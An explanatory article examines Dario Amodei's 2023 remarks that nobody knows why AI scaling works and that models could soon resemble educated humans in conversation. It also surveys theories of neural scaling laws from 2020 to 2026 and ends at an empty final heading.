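# Dario Amodei's 2023 remarks that nobody knows why scaling works and that models could soon resemble educated humans

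## What did Amodei say in August 2023?

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. On 8 August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a two-hour interview with him, and people have quoted two of his answers ever since. In one, Amodei said it was an empirical fact that AI models get better so steadily as their makers enlarge them, and that he had no satisfying explanation for it. In the other, he forecast that within two or three years a model might seem, over an hour's conversation, like a generally well-educated human.

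Amodei had helped establish the regularity he said he could not explain. In *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with Midha, he recounts studying physics and then neuroscience before joining Andrew Ng's speech recognition group at Baidu. He then spent a year at Google Brain and about five at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. At Baidu he tried the simplest experiments he could think of, such as adding layers to a network or training it longer, and the results followed consistent patterns. He first assumed this was peculiar to speech, but by 2017 he had seen the same patterns in video games and robotics.

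Patel first published the interview as *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) - Scaling, Alignment, & AI Progress*. The page is now titled *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, although the conversation opens with Amodei saying he cannot explain the pattern. The transcript on the page is edited. A machine transcript of the audio, under the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), has many more hesitations and a few more hedges. For example, Amodei said "I think" before calling scaling an empirical fact, and the edited version omits it.

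### Loss, parameters and scaling laws

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words, and at each step the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of 2.3, and a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

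At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss depends on scale. Amodei is the last-named author and "provided guidance throughout the project". The team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode vocabulary and word position) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. With plenty of data, and N standing for the number of parameters, the fitted formula was:

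loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The exponent, 0.076, sets how fast the loss falls. Ten times as many parameters multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.076, or about 0.84, whatever the starting size. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.38 for one with a billion. Between those two sizes, the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from about 6% to about 9%. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

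Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power put to its best use, with an exponent of 0.050. Ten times the data therefore leaves about 80% of the loss, and ten times the computing power about 89%. Researchers call measured regularities like these scaling laws. The gains per step are small, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still sums up the 2020 result as a gain of a few percent for each doubling. But the regularity impressed people. The trend in model size held over six orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. The ratio of its width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

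The scaling laws require model size and data to grow together. A model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a performance penalty. The loss curve must also flatten eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach zero loss. The loss above that floor is called the reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their largest models, but in August 2023 Amodei told Patel that the curves were "starting to bend" and that several companies' published model cards showed it.

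The advice researchers drew from the curves had also changed. According to the 2020 fits, a hundred times the computing power should go toward training a model about 29 times larger on only three or four times the data. In his conversation with Midha that September, Amodei gave the rule that model size and data should each grow with the square root of computing power, so each would be ten times larger. The rules were empirical largely in the sense that both came from fitting curves to training runs, and a better set of runs was enough to replace one with the other.

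### The first remark

Patel first asked what fundamentally explains why scaling works. "I think the truth is that we still don't know," Amodei answered. He called it "almost entirely an empirical fact" that one could sense from the data and elsewhere, and added that "we still don't have a satisfying explanation for it". He then offered partial explanations for more than a minute, describing this as "just kind of waving my hands", and ended with the milder "we just don't really know for sure." The familiar summary, that nobody knows why scaling works, is a paraphrase and slightly stronger than what he said.

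Part of the phenomenon made sense to Amodei. Language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones. A model learns the common ones early (his example was parts of speech and their order) and then finds increasingly subtle correlations. This would explain why each tenfold increase in scale captures a bit more of the tail and lowers the loss.

Amodei was puzzled by the smoothness of scaling. "Why does it scale so smoothly with parameters?" he asked, and then asked the same about data. A long tail by itself only implies that bigger models should do better. They could improve in sudden jumps separated by long flat stretches, but the observed curves are smooth. Amodei also compared the parameters to a bucket and the data to water. The comparison explains why the two have to grow in proportion, but he did not think it explained the smooth curve. He briefly mentioned, as one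 idea among several, a geometrical account from Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief scientist.

### Why loss does not predict abilities

Patel then asked whether one could at least predict the loss at which a particular ability would appear. Amodei said that this was "much less predictable" than the average loss, which was "sometimes predictable even to several significant figures", a precision he had not expected outside physics. He compared this to the weather, where long-run averages are easy to forecast but the weather on a particular day is very hard. When he worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, nobody could tell from the curve when a model would start to do arithmetic or write code, and these abilities sometimes appeared abruptly.

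Amodei used addition as his example. The share of sums a model gets right can rise suddenly, but the probability it gives to the right answer may have been climbing for a long time, from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. That climb halves the loss on that answer, from 13.8 to 6.9, while an exam that counts only correct answers would show a score near zero throughout. Amodei thought some continuous process was at work in many such cases, and said of it, "I don't understand it at all." In *AI 24 Week of the Podcast*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether tracking the probability of an unwanted output could give warning before a model ever produces it. That would help with an output somebody has already thought to look for, but it would not show when the ability will arrive.

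Amodei described a second gap between loss and ability when Patel asked what he would conclude if progress stopped. He guessed that the problem would be the loss itself. High-level programming depends on a small number of rare tokens, but an average over all tokens mostly reflects the common ones, so the loss could keep falling while the model got no better at predicting the rare ones. He did not expect this to happen.

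A company can use a scaling law to predict that its next model will have a loss of, say, 2.38. But no known value of the loss corresponds to talking like an educated person, and by Amodei's own account nobody could work one out in advance. He therefore had to base his second remark on other evidence. He had watched abilities improve from one generation to the next, including mathematics and programming over the previous six months, and he expected spending on the largest models to rise about a hundredfold while chips and algorithms also improved. These are reasonable grounds for a guess, but they are less precise than the loss curves. He also volunteered that his record was mixed. After GPT-3 he had thought that models already grasped much of the essence of language, and had wondered whether further scaling was the best use of effort, but models still had a good deal of room to improve.

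### The second remark

About 28 minutes in, Patel asked Amodei to estimate when "something kind of human level" would arrive. Amodei replied, "It depends on the thresholds." He said a model that seems "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who chats with it "for an hour or so" "could be not very far away at all", and added, "I think that could happen in two or three years." Two to three years from publication is August 2025 to August 2026.

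Amodei said "could" in both of those sentences. He said the main thing that would stop models from reaching that level was a slowdown for safety reasons, whether a company or the whole industry chose one or a government imposed restrictions. Considering only the "logistical and economic ability to scale", he thought the goal was close.

He suspected that a model that passed the hour of conversation would not be existentially dangerous, and said it might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change how the economy works. Those thresholds would come at various later times, he said, and the picture got "a little murky" beyond the conversation threshold. But a few minutes earlier, he had gone through a similar list and said he suspected all of them would "come within a few years".

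At the end of the answer, Amodei restated the forecast slightly differently, describing a model that "kind of sounds like a reasonably generally educated human across the board". This version lowers the level of education slightly and adds that the ability must be broad. Models' abilities were uneven in 2023. Earlier in the interview, Amodei had described models that were close to superhuman at writing a page without the letter E but were only beginning to prove simple theorems. Asked what Claude would be worth as an employee, he compared it to an intern in most areas.

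Patel asked why a model that could pass a Turing test for an educated person would not be able to replace people in the economy. Amodei gave two reasons. First, a model that is better than the average person at every task is of limited use in a field like AI research, where the aim is to speed up the thousand best experts. Second, companies are slow to fit new tools into their work, for reasons that simple economic models leave out. He expected AI models to do most of the work eventually, but thought getting there would be "a mess".

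Amodei gave no probability for his forecast about the hour-long conversation. About ten minutes later, he said of his two-to-three-year statements that "it could be 50-50", but by then he and Patel were discussing misuse. Patel had brought up Amodei's Senate testimony that models might enable large-scale bioterrorism within two or three years, and had asked whether such worries would look as overblown as the caution over GPT-2. Amodei replied that there was "a substantial risk" and that he would not put it at 100%. His phrase "all these statements" could include the earlier forecast, but he used it in a sentence about a danger, so the 50-50 figure applies to that danger.

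### How others retold it

The Dwarkesh Podcast itself was the first to shorten the second remark, in the montage of clips that opened the episode. The first clip kept only the part about a generally well-educated human in two or three years, and left out the thresholds, the hour of conversation and the safety exception.

Marketing AI Institute's *Brace Yourself* went further, with the headline "AI Expert Forecasts Human-Level AI in Just 2-3 Years". Patel had used the words "human level" in his question, so the phrase had some basis, and the article kept Amodei's point that economic effects might take longer. Its worse error was in describing his reasoning. In the article's account, Amodei could forecast general human-level intelligence because models follow a predictable path to new capabilities. He had told Patel nearly the opposite in the first five minutes, that the loss is predictable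 but specific abilities are not.

In 2025, Cody Fenwick used the second remark more carefully on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoting it word for word to correct another user's summary of Amodei's views. Fenwick compared it with a statement from that February, in which Amodei expected AI to resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. Fenwick argued that these are different ideas and can reasonably have different dates. But even this quotation stops at "two or three years", just before the safety exception and the later thresholds.

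Amodei's remark that nobody knows why scaling works has been repeated more widely than his forecast. Patel and Gavin Leech included it in *The Scaling Era*, a book of excerpts from Patel's interviews that Stripe Press published in October 2025. According to American Affairs' *Between Hype and History*, the book prints Amodei's "we still don't know" directly before Kaplan's view of the same question. The last full chapter collects the interviewees' dates for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which range from 2025 to 2040. Arena Magazine's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence* points out that the term means different things to different people. Amodei did not use it in his forecast, which was that in two or three years a model could resemble an educated human in an hour of conversation.

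Patel reworded Amodei's forecast when he interviewed him again early in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled it as a forecast of systems that, after an hour's conversation, would be "hard to tell … apart from" a generally well-educated human, and told Amodei that he had been right. In 2023 Amodei had said that the model would be like such a person, not that nobody could tell the difference, although he did not object when Patel mentioned a Turing test. Mowshowitz distinguished the two claims in *AI 24 Week of the Podcast*, within days of the original interview. He wrote that he would be surprised if people could not identify a program as a machine within two or three years, but not if it offered a similar quality of intellectual conversation by then.

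## What explanations of scaling existed in 2023, and what did they leave open?

By August 2023, each of Amodei's partial explanations corresponded to published work. Kaplan and colleagues had also expressed his doubt in their 2020 paper, writing in a list of caveats that they did not "have a solid theoretical understanding for any of our proposed scaling laws". They hoped for a theory that would explain scaling laws as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics, by deriving the regularities of the whole from the behaviour of its parts. Over the next three years, researchers made several attempts at such a theory.

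### The long tail of patterns

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out the long-tail idea for the simplest learner he could devise. The learner receives a stream of labelled items, such as words, and memorises each label, so it makes errors only on items it has not encountered before. After n examples, it has probably encountered every item that makes up more than about 1/n of the stream and missed most of the rarer ones.

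The error rate therefore depends on how common the rare items are. If there are only a few items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, much faster than the loss of any language model. Of the cases Hutter worked through, only power-law frequencies gave exponents as small as the observed ones. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, with the most common English word appearing about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. Hutter tried the learner on the first 20,469 words of a book and found that a power law fitted its errors reasonably well, though on longer stretches the errors fell faster than the fit. He called the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, but believed it captured a true reason for the scaling laws.

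Five months before Amodei's interview, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They supposed that everything a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A piece might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a procedure for adding numbers. A model either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most useful pieces first. They also assumed that usefulness follows a power law, so that the kth most useful piece helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(1+a), for some positive a.

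The scaling law then follows by addition. A model that has learned the n most useful pieces still pays for all the others, so its reducible loss is proportional to the sum of the remaining terms:

(n+1)^−(1+a) + (n+2)^−(1+a) + (n+3)^−(1+a) + … ≈ n^−a / a

Multiplying the number of pieces, n, by ten divides the reducible loss by 10^a, whatever the starting point. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count, so the reducible loss falls as a power law in the parameter count, with the same exponent a.

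Suppose a is 1, so that the second piece matters a quarter as much as the first and the third a ninth as much. A model has about 6% of its reducible loss left after learning 10 pieces, 0.6% after 100, and 0.06% after 1,000. The tail for language would have to be far heavier. With a at 0.076, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured for parameters, a model would still have about a third of its reducible loss left after learning a million pieces.

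The exponent for data is smaller than the one for parameters because rare pieces take many examples to find. If a is 1, the piece of rank 100 turns up a hundredth as often as the piece of rank 10. To get ten times further down the list, a model needs ten times the parameters but a hundred times the data, and its loss falls to a tenth. In general, the data needed to learn the first n pieces grows as n^(1+a), so the loss falls as data grows, with exponent a/(1+a). Hutter had found the same exponent for his memorising learner.

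This theory offers an answer to Amodei's question about smoothness. A model acquires each piece abruptly, but there are so many pieces that the average loss shows no steps. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, whose frequencies they set to follow a power law. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Even here, the theory was only roughly right about the exponents. For training time, it predicted 0.29, but the experiment gave 0.45.

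The evidence from real language models was weaker. The team used Pythia, a public family of models, in sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On most tokens, the loss fell gradually over several model sizes instead of dropping at one. This could still fit the theory if most tokens depend on many pieces at once, but the authors conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

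"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for the power law in the individual skills a model learns. The paper grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well by how the loss on each token responded to small changes in the parameters. Many groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Pythia's loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies that a log-log plot of group size against rank should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The agreement is weak evidence because that margin would fit any scaling exponent from 0.04 to 0.44.

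Comparing the exponents for data and parameters is a stricter test, because the theory requires the data exponent to be smaller. Kaplan and colleagues found the reverse, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. In Pythia, the exponent for training time was between 0.037 and 0.06, while the theory predicts 0.077. Michaud and colleagues gathered exponents from many studies and judged them "too messy to definitively support or contradict our model". Some of this inconsistency may come from how the exponents were fitted. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that ignoring the floor under the loss, as the 2020 formulas do, can understate an exponent by more than half.

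### The dimension of the data

Kaplan's own explanation, which Amodei mentioned in passing, works without a long tail. Sharma and Kaplan published it in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), three months after the original scaling laws. It starts from the observation that data usually vary in fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but far fewer variables, such as pose, lighting and expression, account for most of the differences between such photographs. These variables trace out a surface that mathematicians call a manifold, and the number of variables, d, is its dimension.

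Sharma and Kaplan supposed that a network with N parameters divides this surface into about N cells and makes a separate approximation in each. The exponent follows in three steps:

1. The number of cells of width s that fit on a d-dimensional surface is proportional to s^−d, so N cells have a width of about N^(−1/d).
2. Common kinds of network approximate a curved function by flat pieces. The error of a flat piece grows with the square of its width, so it is proportional to N^(−2/d).
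3. Close to its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

With four dimensions, the exponent is 1. Halving the width of the cells takes 16 times as many parameters and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. With more dimensions, the same improvement takes far more parameters. An exponent of 0.076 corresponds to about 53 dimensions, where halving the width would take 2^53, or nine million billion, times as many.

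High dimension also explains why the curve is smooth over such a long range. In 53 dimensions, a millionfold increase in parameters narrows each cell by only 23%, and so small a change in resolution would be unlikely to produce jumps in the loss. The paper also points out that mathematicians define the dimension of a fractal by the number of pieces needed to approximate it to a given accuracy, which is presumably why Amodei spoke of "fractal manifold dimension".

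To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan needed to measure d separately from the exponent. They recorded the activity in a trained network's final layer for thousands of inputs and estimated the dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. They started with artificial data, training networks of many sizes to imitate a randomly set "teacher" network that computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs. The measured dimension matched 4 divided by the exponent almost exactly. When the teacher's function was a sum of separate parts, the exponent depended on the dimension of the largest part rather than the total, as they had predicted. The formula also fit a simple image classifier well.

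The theory fit language less well. In a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, the measured dimension was at least 90, not the 53 implied by the observed exponent of 0.076. With a dimension of 90, the exponent would be 0.044, and ten times the parameters would leave 90% of the loss instead of the observed 84%. Strictly, the theory says only that the exponent should be at least about 4/d, where d is the dimension, because a function with special structure is easier to learn, and 0.076 satisfies that. But the paper acknowledges that equality "would have been more exciting". The method for measuring dimension was reliable only up to about 20, and within a single passage of text it gave about 7. The paper concludes that one number might not describe the geometry of language well.

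### Two regimes, and the bucket of water

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Bahri, Dyer and colleagues including Sharma and Kaplan, extended the geometrical argument from parameters to data. With D training examples, the distance from a new case to the nearest example is about D^(−1/d). This distance shrinks as D grows, so the loss should fall with data much as it does with parameters. The team proved that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d) if the function and the network are both smooth and the network fits every training example exactly. The faster rate, with an exponent of 4/d, remained an estimate.

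They called this resolution-limited scaling. It applies when the growing resource is the scarce one, and its exponent depends on the data. If the growing resource is already plentiful, the loss approaches a plateau set by the other resource. The remaining gap comes from chance, such as which examples happened to be in the training set, and it shrinks to a tenth with ten times the data. Bahri and colleagues called this variance-limited scaling and confirmed the exponent of 1 across a variety of networks and datasets. An exponent of 1 is much too large to explain the language-model curves, so explaining them requires the resolution-limited account. The tests of that account were less conclusive, because on standard image datasets Bahri and colleagues found the relation between exponent and dimension "less clear" than on artificial data.

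Bahri and colleagues also solved a simplified case, in which a model adds up fixed features of the data with adjustable weights. If the importance of the features falls with rank as k^−(1+a), the loss falls with exponent a, by the same sum as in the long-tail account. If the data lie on a smooth surface, the dimension of the surface limits how slowly the importance can fall. The long tail and the geometry may therefore partly describe the same thing, and *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) later presented a model that includes versions of both as special cases. However, parameters and data have the same exponent in the simplified case but different exponents in the theory of Michaud and colleagues.

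*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) provided the evidence for Amodei's bucket-and-water comparison. It found, from over 400 trained models, that each doubling of parameters called for a doubling of tokens. Maloney, Roberts and Sully, the last of whom worked at Anthropic, derived the same rule for a simplified model in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). Roughly, each new example lets the model learn one more feature of the data, which takes one more parameter to store. Michaud and colleagues' theory gives nearly the same rule. With a at 0.076, twice the parameters would need 2.1 times the data.

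As Amodei recognised, this does not explain the power law, because doubling how much a model can hold might reduce the loss by 5% or by half. Maloney and colleagues got their power law by assuming one in the data, and they showed that their model produces no scaling law without it. They also found that the scaling should break down once the parameters or the examples outnumber the features from which the data arise, but nobody knew how many features text has.

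### Was "we still don't know" fair?

Amodei arguably undersold the theory. He told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it was "not clear at all" why models scale so smoothly, but there were at least two plausible explanations. The smoothness could come from averaging over very many small steps, or from a high-dimensional surface that each increase in model size resolves only slightly better. The second explanation is geometrical, and Hutter pointed out that mathematicians had established this kind of power law for approximating smooth functions by the 1990s. They had also shown that no reasonable method could do better without further assumptions. Sharma and Kaplan had correctly predicted exponents on artificial data.

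But these theories mostly explained one regularity by assuming another that was itself unexplained. Hutter, Michaud and colleagues, and Maloney and colleagues all derived a power law in the loss by assuming one in the data, as Bahri and colleagues did in their simplified case. Zipf's law supports that assumption for words, but nobody had shown that it holds for the skills a language model learns. The geometrical argument doesn't need that assumption, but it requires a fixed dimension, and nobody could measure one reliably for language. The proofs covered memorising learners, weighted sums of fixed features, and networks fitting smooth functions exactly, but not large language models trained on text.

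None of these theories had predicted a real language model's exponent in advance. Researchers measured it as 0.076 and then compared the theories with that value. Sharma and Kaplan came closest to an independent prediction, but the dimension they measured in GPT-2 would have given an exponent little more than half the observed one. In 2023, a company that wanted to predict a larger model's performance still had to train smaller models and extrapolate from their results.

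Amodei was right that there was no satisfying explanation, though "not clear at all" was too strong. Several explanations could account for a smooth power law, but there was not enough evidence to tell which of them, if any, applied to language models. Eight months later, the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three explanations of resolution-limited scaling and still described the causes of scaling laws as "poorly understood".

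## Does anyone know now why scaling works?

Researchers still disagree about why scaling works, but by 2026 their theories had begun to make numerical predictions about real language models. Some researchers derive the exponents in scaling laws from the statistics of the training text. Others derive them from how neural networks store information and learn, and expect similar exponents whatever the text. The two accounts predict very different gains from extra data.

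### Exponents from the statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponents of small language models, a kind of prediction that was missing in 2023. Their theory concerns how far back in a text a model can find words that help it predict the next one. The word "umbrella" makes "rain" more likely a few words later, and very slightly more likely fifty words later. A model has to learn such links from examples, and a faint link is hard to tell from coincidence until the model has been trained on a great deal of text. More data therefore lets the model use more distant words to predict the next word with less uncertainty.

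The exponent follows in three steps:

1. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^−β.
2. In a sample of D tokens, coincidence alone produces correlations of about D^(−1/2). A real correlation stands out only if it is larger than that, so the greatest usable distance is about D^(1/(2β)).
3. As a model uses more of the preceding tokens, its uncertainty about the next one falls toward a floor as n^−γ. Putting in the distance from step 2 makes the reducible loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

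The team measured β and γ for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent | Reducible loss left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 65% |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 72% |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text increases the usable distance by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or 3.7. This multiplies the remaining uncertainty by 3.7^−0.325, or 0.65.

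Cagnetta and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on increasingly large portions of each collection. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the margins of error, over up to 10 of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve and all 8 on the WikiText curve. In a more detailed test, the team plotted a separate learning curve for each number of preceding tokens. The curves looked quite different, but as predicted, they almost coincided after the team rescaled them using only β and γ.

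The prediction depends partly on the models. The team estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because the number of possible passages grows too quickly with their length for anyone to measure γ by counting. Several kinds of network gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of the words within its usable distance. The team confirmed this for distances of up to 12 tokens and expects it to fail for shallow networks.

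The experiments were small, with a greatest usable distance of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first. The theory also applies only when data is the limiting factor, so it does not explain why loss falls so smoothly with parameters, which was Amodei's first question.

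Other researchers have tried to answer that question with the long tail of patterns. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) derives scaling laws for parameters, data and training time from an assumed power law in the frequency of patterns. Its exponent for parameters includes a factor for how efficiently a network turns parameters into learned patterns, which the paper assumes rather than derives. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) works out how loss falls with size for a toy model with realistic word frequencies, and its curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. But a bigram model predicts each word from the previous word alone, which leaves out most of what a language model learns.

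### Power laws from data that contain none

In January 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues showed that loss can follow a power law even when nothing in the data does. They joined 8,192 points with about 50,000 random links, then generated sequences by repeatedly moving from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour. These sequences have no long tail, because most points have a similar number of links, about 13, and so none is very common or very rare. The influence of earlier steps also fades exponentially.

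The team trained small transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, to predict the next point. The loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted worse, with a squared error about 7 times larger for parameters and 24 times larger for data.

Amodei's explanation began with a long tail of ever subtler correlations. The random walks show that the loss can follow a power law without one, so the smooth curves alone are not evidence for his sketch, though a long tail could still be what matters in language. The result also fits poorly with the theory based on the dimension of the data, because these points do not lie on any obvious surface.

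Part of the result is unsurprising, because a program that only counted how often each point followed every other point would show the variance-limited scaling that Bahri and colleagues described, with an exponent of 1. This does not explain why the transformers improved more slowly than that as data increased, or why they followed a power law in parameters at all. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger networks may make good solutions easier for training to find, but they did not test this.

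The data still affected the exponents when the team trained similar networks on sequences of increasing complexity. The parameter exponent was 0.98 for text that preserved only the frequencies of neighbouring word pairs, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 for real text. The data exponent fell less, from 0.55 to 0.41. A theory based only on the network would have to explain why the exponents vary with the data.

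### Exponents from the network

The most developed theory of this kind comes from a group around Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore at MIT. It began with *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), which concerns a model's width, the length of the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent each token. With a few thousand numbers, a model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens and many more abstract concepts. It can give each one a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model's width. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so the model has to let directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap makes the model partly confuse the concepts that the directions stand for.

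If a model spreads many directions as evenly as it can, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, where m is the model's width. The error from confusing concepts is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss. The argument is geometric and depends little on how common each concept is.

Liu and colleagues tested it on a toy network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it, varying how much the network used superposition. With little superposition, the network represented the most common features and ignored the rest, and the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, as in the long-tail theories. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies declined as a power law, exponentially or linearly. Only very uneven frequencies changed the exponent. In four families of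 public language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the overlaps shrank roughly as predicted. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, a little below the predicted 1.

In June 2026, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined this result with two others into a single formula:

loss = a / T^(1/3) + b / width + c / depth + floor

T is training time, measured as the sum of the sizes of the training steps, and depth is the number of layers in the network. The depth term is based on the assumption that the layers make similar small corrections, each with its own error, so the errors partly average out as layers are added. The coefficients a, b and c depend on the text and the network's design, but the exponents do not.

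The exponent of one-third comes from softmax, the function by which a network turns scores into probabilities. To be nearly certain of one option, a network must make its scores large. Suppose their typical size is s:

1. When s is large, almost all the remaining loss comes from close calls, in which the two best options have nearly equal scores. The proportion of close calls falls as 1/s, so the loss does too.
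2. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s².
3. A quantity that grows at a rate of 1/s² grows as the cube root of time. The loss therefore falls as T^(−1/3).

Doubling the scores halves this part of the loss, but it takes eight times as long. The data only needs a steady supply of cases where the choice is close; it doesn't have to contain a power law.

The effect of computing power follows from the formula. The number of parameters is roughly 12 × width² × depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the width and depth terms each fall inversely with the cube root of the parameter count. When a model reads its training text only once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the time term falls inversely with the cube root of the data. Computing power is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, and is best used by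 increasing both in the same proportion. The reducible loss then falls as computing power to the power −1/6. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 64 times the computing power, enough for eight times the parameters and eight times the data.

The formula also accounts for Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a network's shape hardly matters. Liu and Gore estimate that the best width is about 64 times the depth, but that any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%.

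The evidence is strongest for training time. When the authors let the exponent vary in four Pythia models, the fitted values were between 0.31 and 0.37. Two published estimates of the data exponent for the Chinchilla models, the ones trained for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, are 0.28 and 0.37. The evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker, since the Pythia fit used six models to determine three numbers. In most of their tests, the authors also fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients. This shows that the formula is compatible with the data but does not rule out other formulas. They present the formula as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

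Other analyses suggest that the exponents are less constant. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size and found data exponents between about 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. These values changed with the range of data included in the fit. *Skaling* (2026) reports that formulas that simply add a term for model size to a term for data can give a loss that is off by several percent when the model is very large relative to the data, or the reverse. Liu and Gore claim only that their sum holds for large, well-trained models, so such errors limit where the formula applies but don't refute it.

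Researchers are also still revising their account of the mechanism. Liu and Gore's group first traced the one-third exponent to the softmax that produces a model's final predictions. Then in September 2026, in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore trained a small Pythia model in a way that bypassed this step. The loss still eventually fell with an exponent of about one-third. The scores that kept growing were in attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use. The exponent matched the prediction, but the explanation for it had changed within seven months. Earlier work on the depth term had also left unexplained why the layers behave so similarly, according to *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), which looks for the cause in attention too.

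### Can both accounts be right?

The two theories predict different rates of improvement from extra text. Halving the reducible loss takes eight times the data if the exponent is one-third, but about 42 times as much for TinyStories and 136 times as much for WikiText with the exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted.

Liu and Gore propose that each theory describes a different stage of training. Early on, a model spreads its probabilities widely and its scores are small, so softmax is almost linear and the exponent depends on the text. Later, the predictions become sharper, softmax becomes strongly nonlinear, and the exponent becomes one-third. They report that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match early language-model training and that the loss falls more steeply afterwards.

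Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. In their September paper, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore object that Cagnetta and colleagues ignored the floor below which the loss cannot fall, an omission that tends to make exponents look too small. Cagnetta and colleagues' prediction and the curves used to test it both leave out the floor, so they could agree and still understate how fast the reducible loss falls. The theories also address somewhat different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues ask how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text with ample model size and computing power, while Liu and Gore follow a model through a single pass over its data.

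Researchers could test the two accounts against each other by taking several collections of text with different values of β and γ, and training large models on each for much longer than Cagnetta and colleagues did. The exponents should stay different if the text sets them, but all approach one-third if Liu and Gore are right. Reusing data would provide another test. Liu and Gore think that the number of steps limits training, and that a model could keep improving by training repeatedly on the same text, provided the text is large and varied enough. On the other theory, repetition should help much less, because it provides no new evidence about faint correlations.

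### Is "we still don't know" still true?

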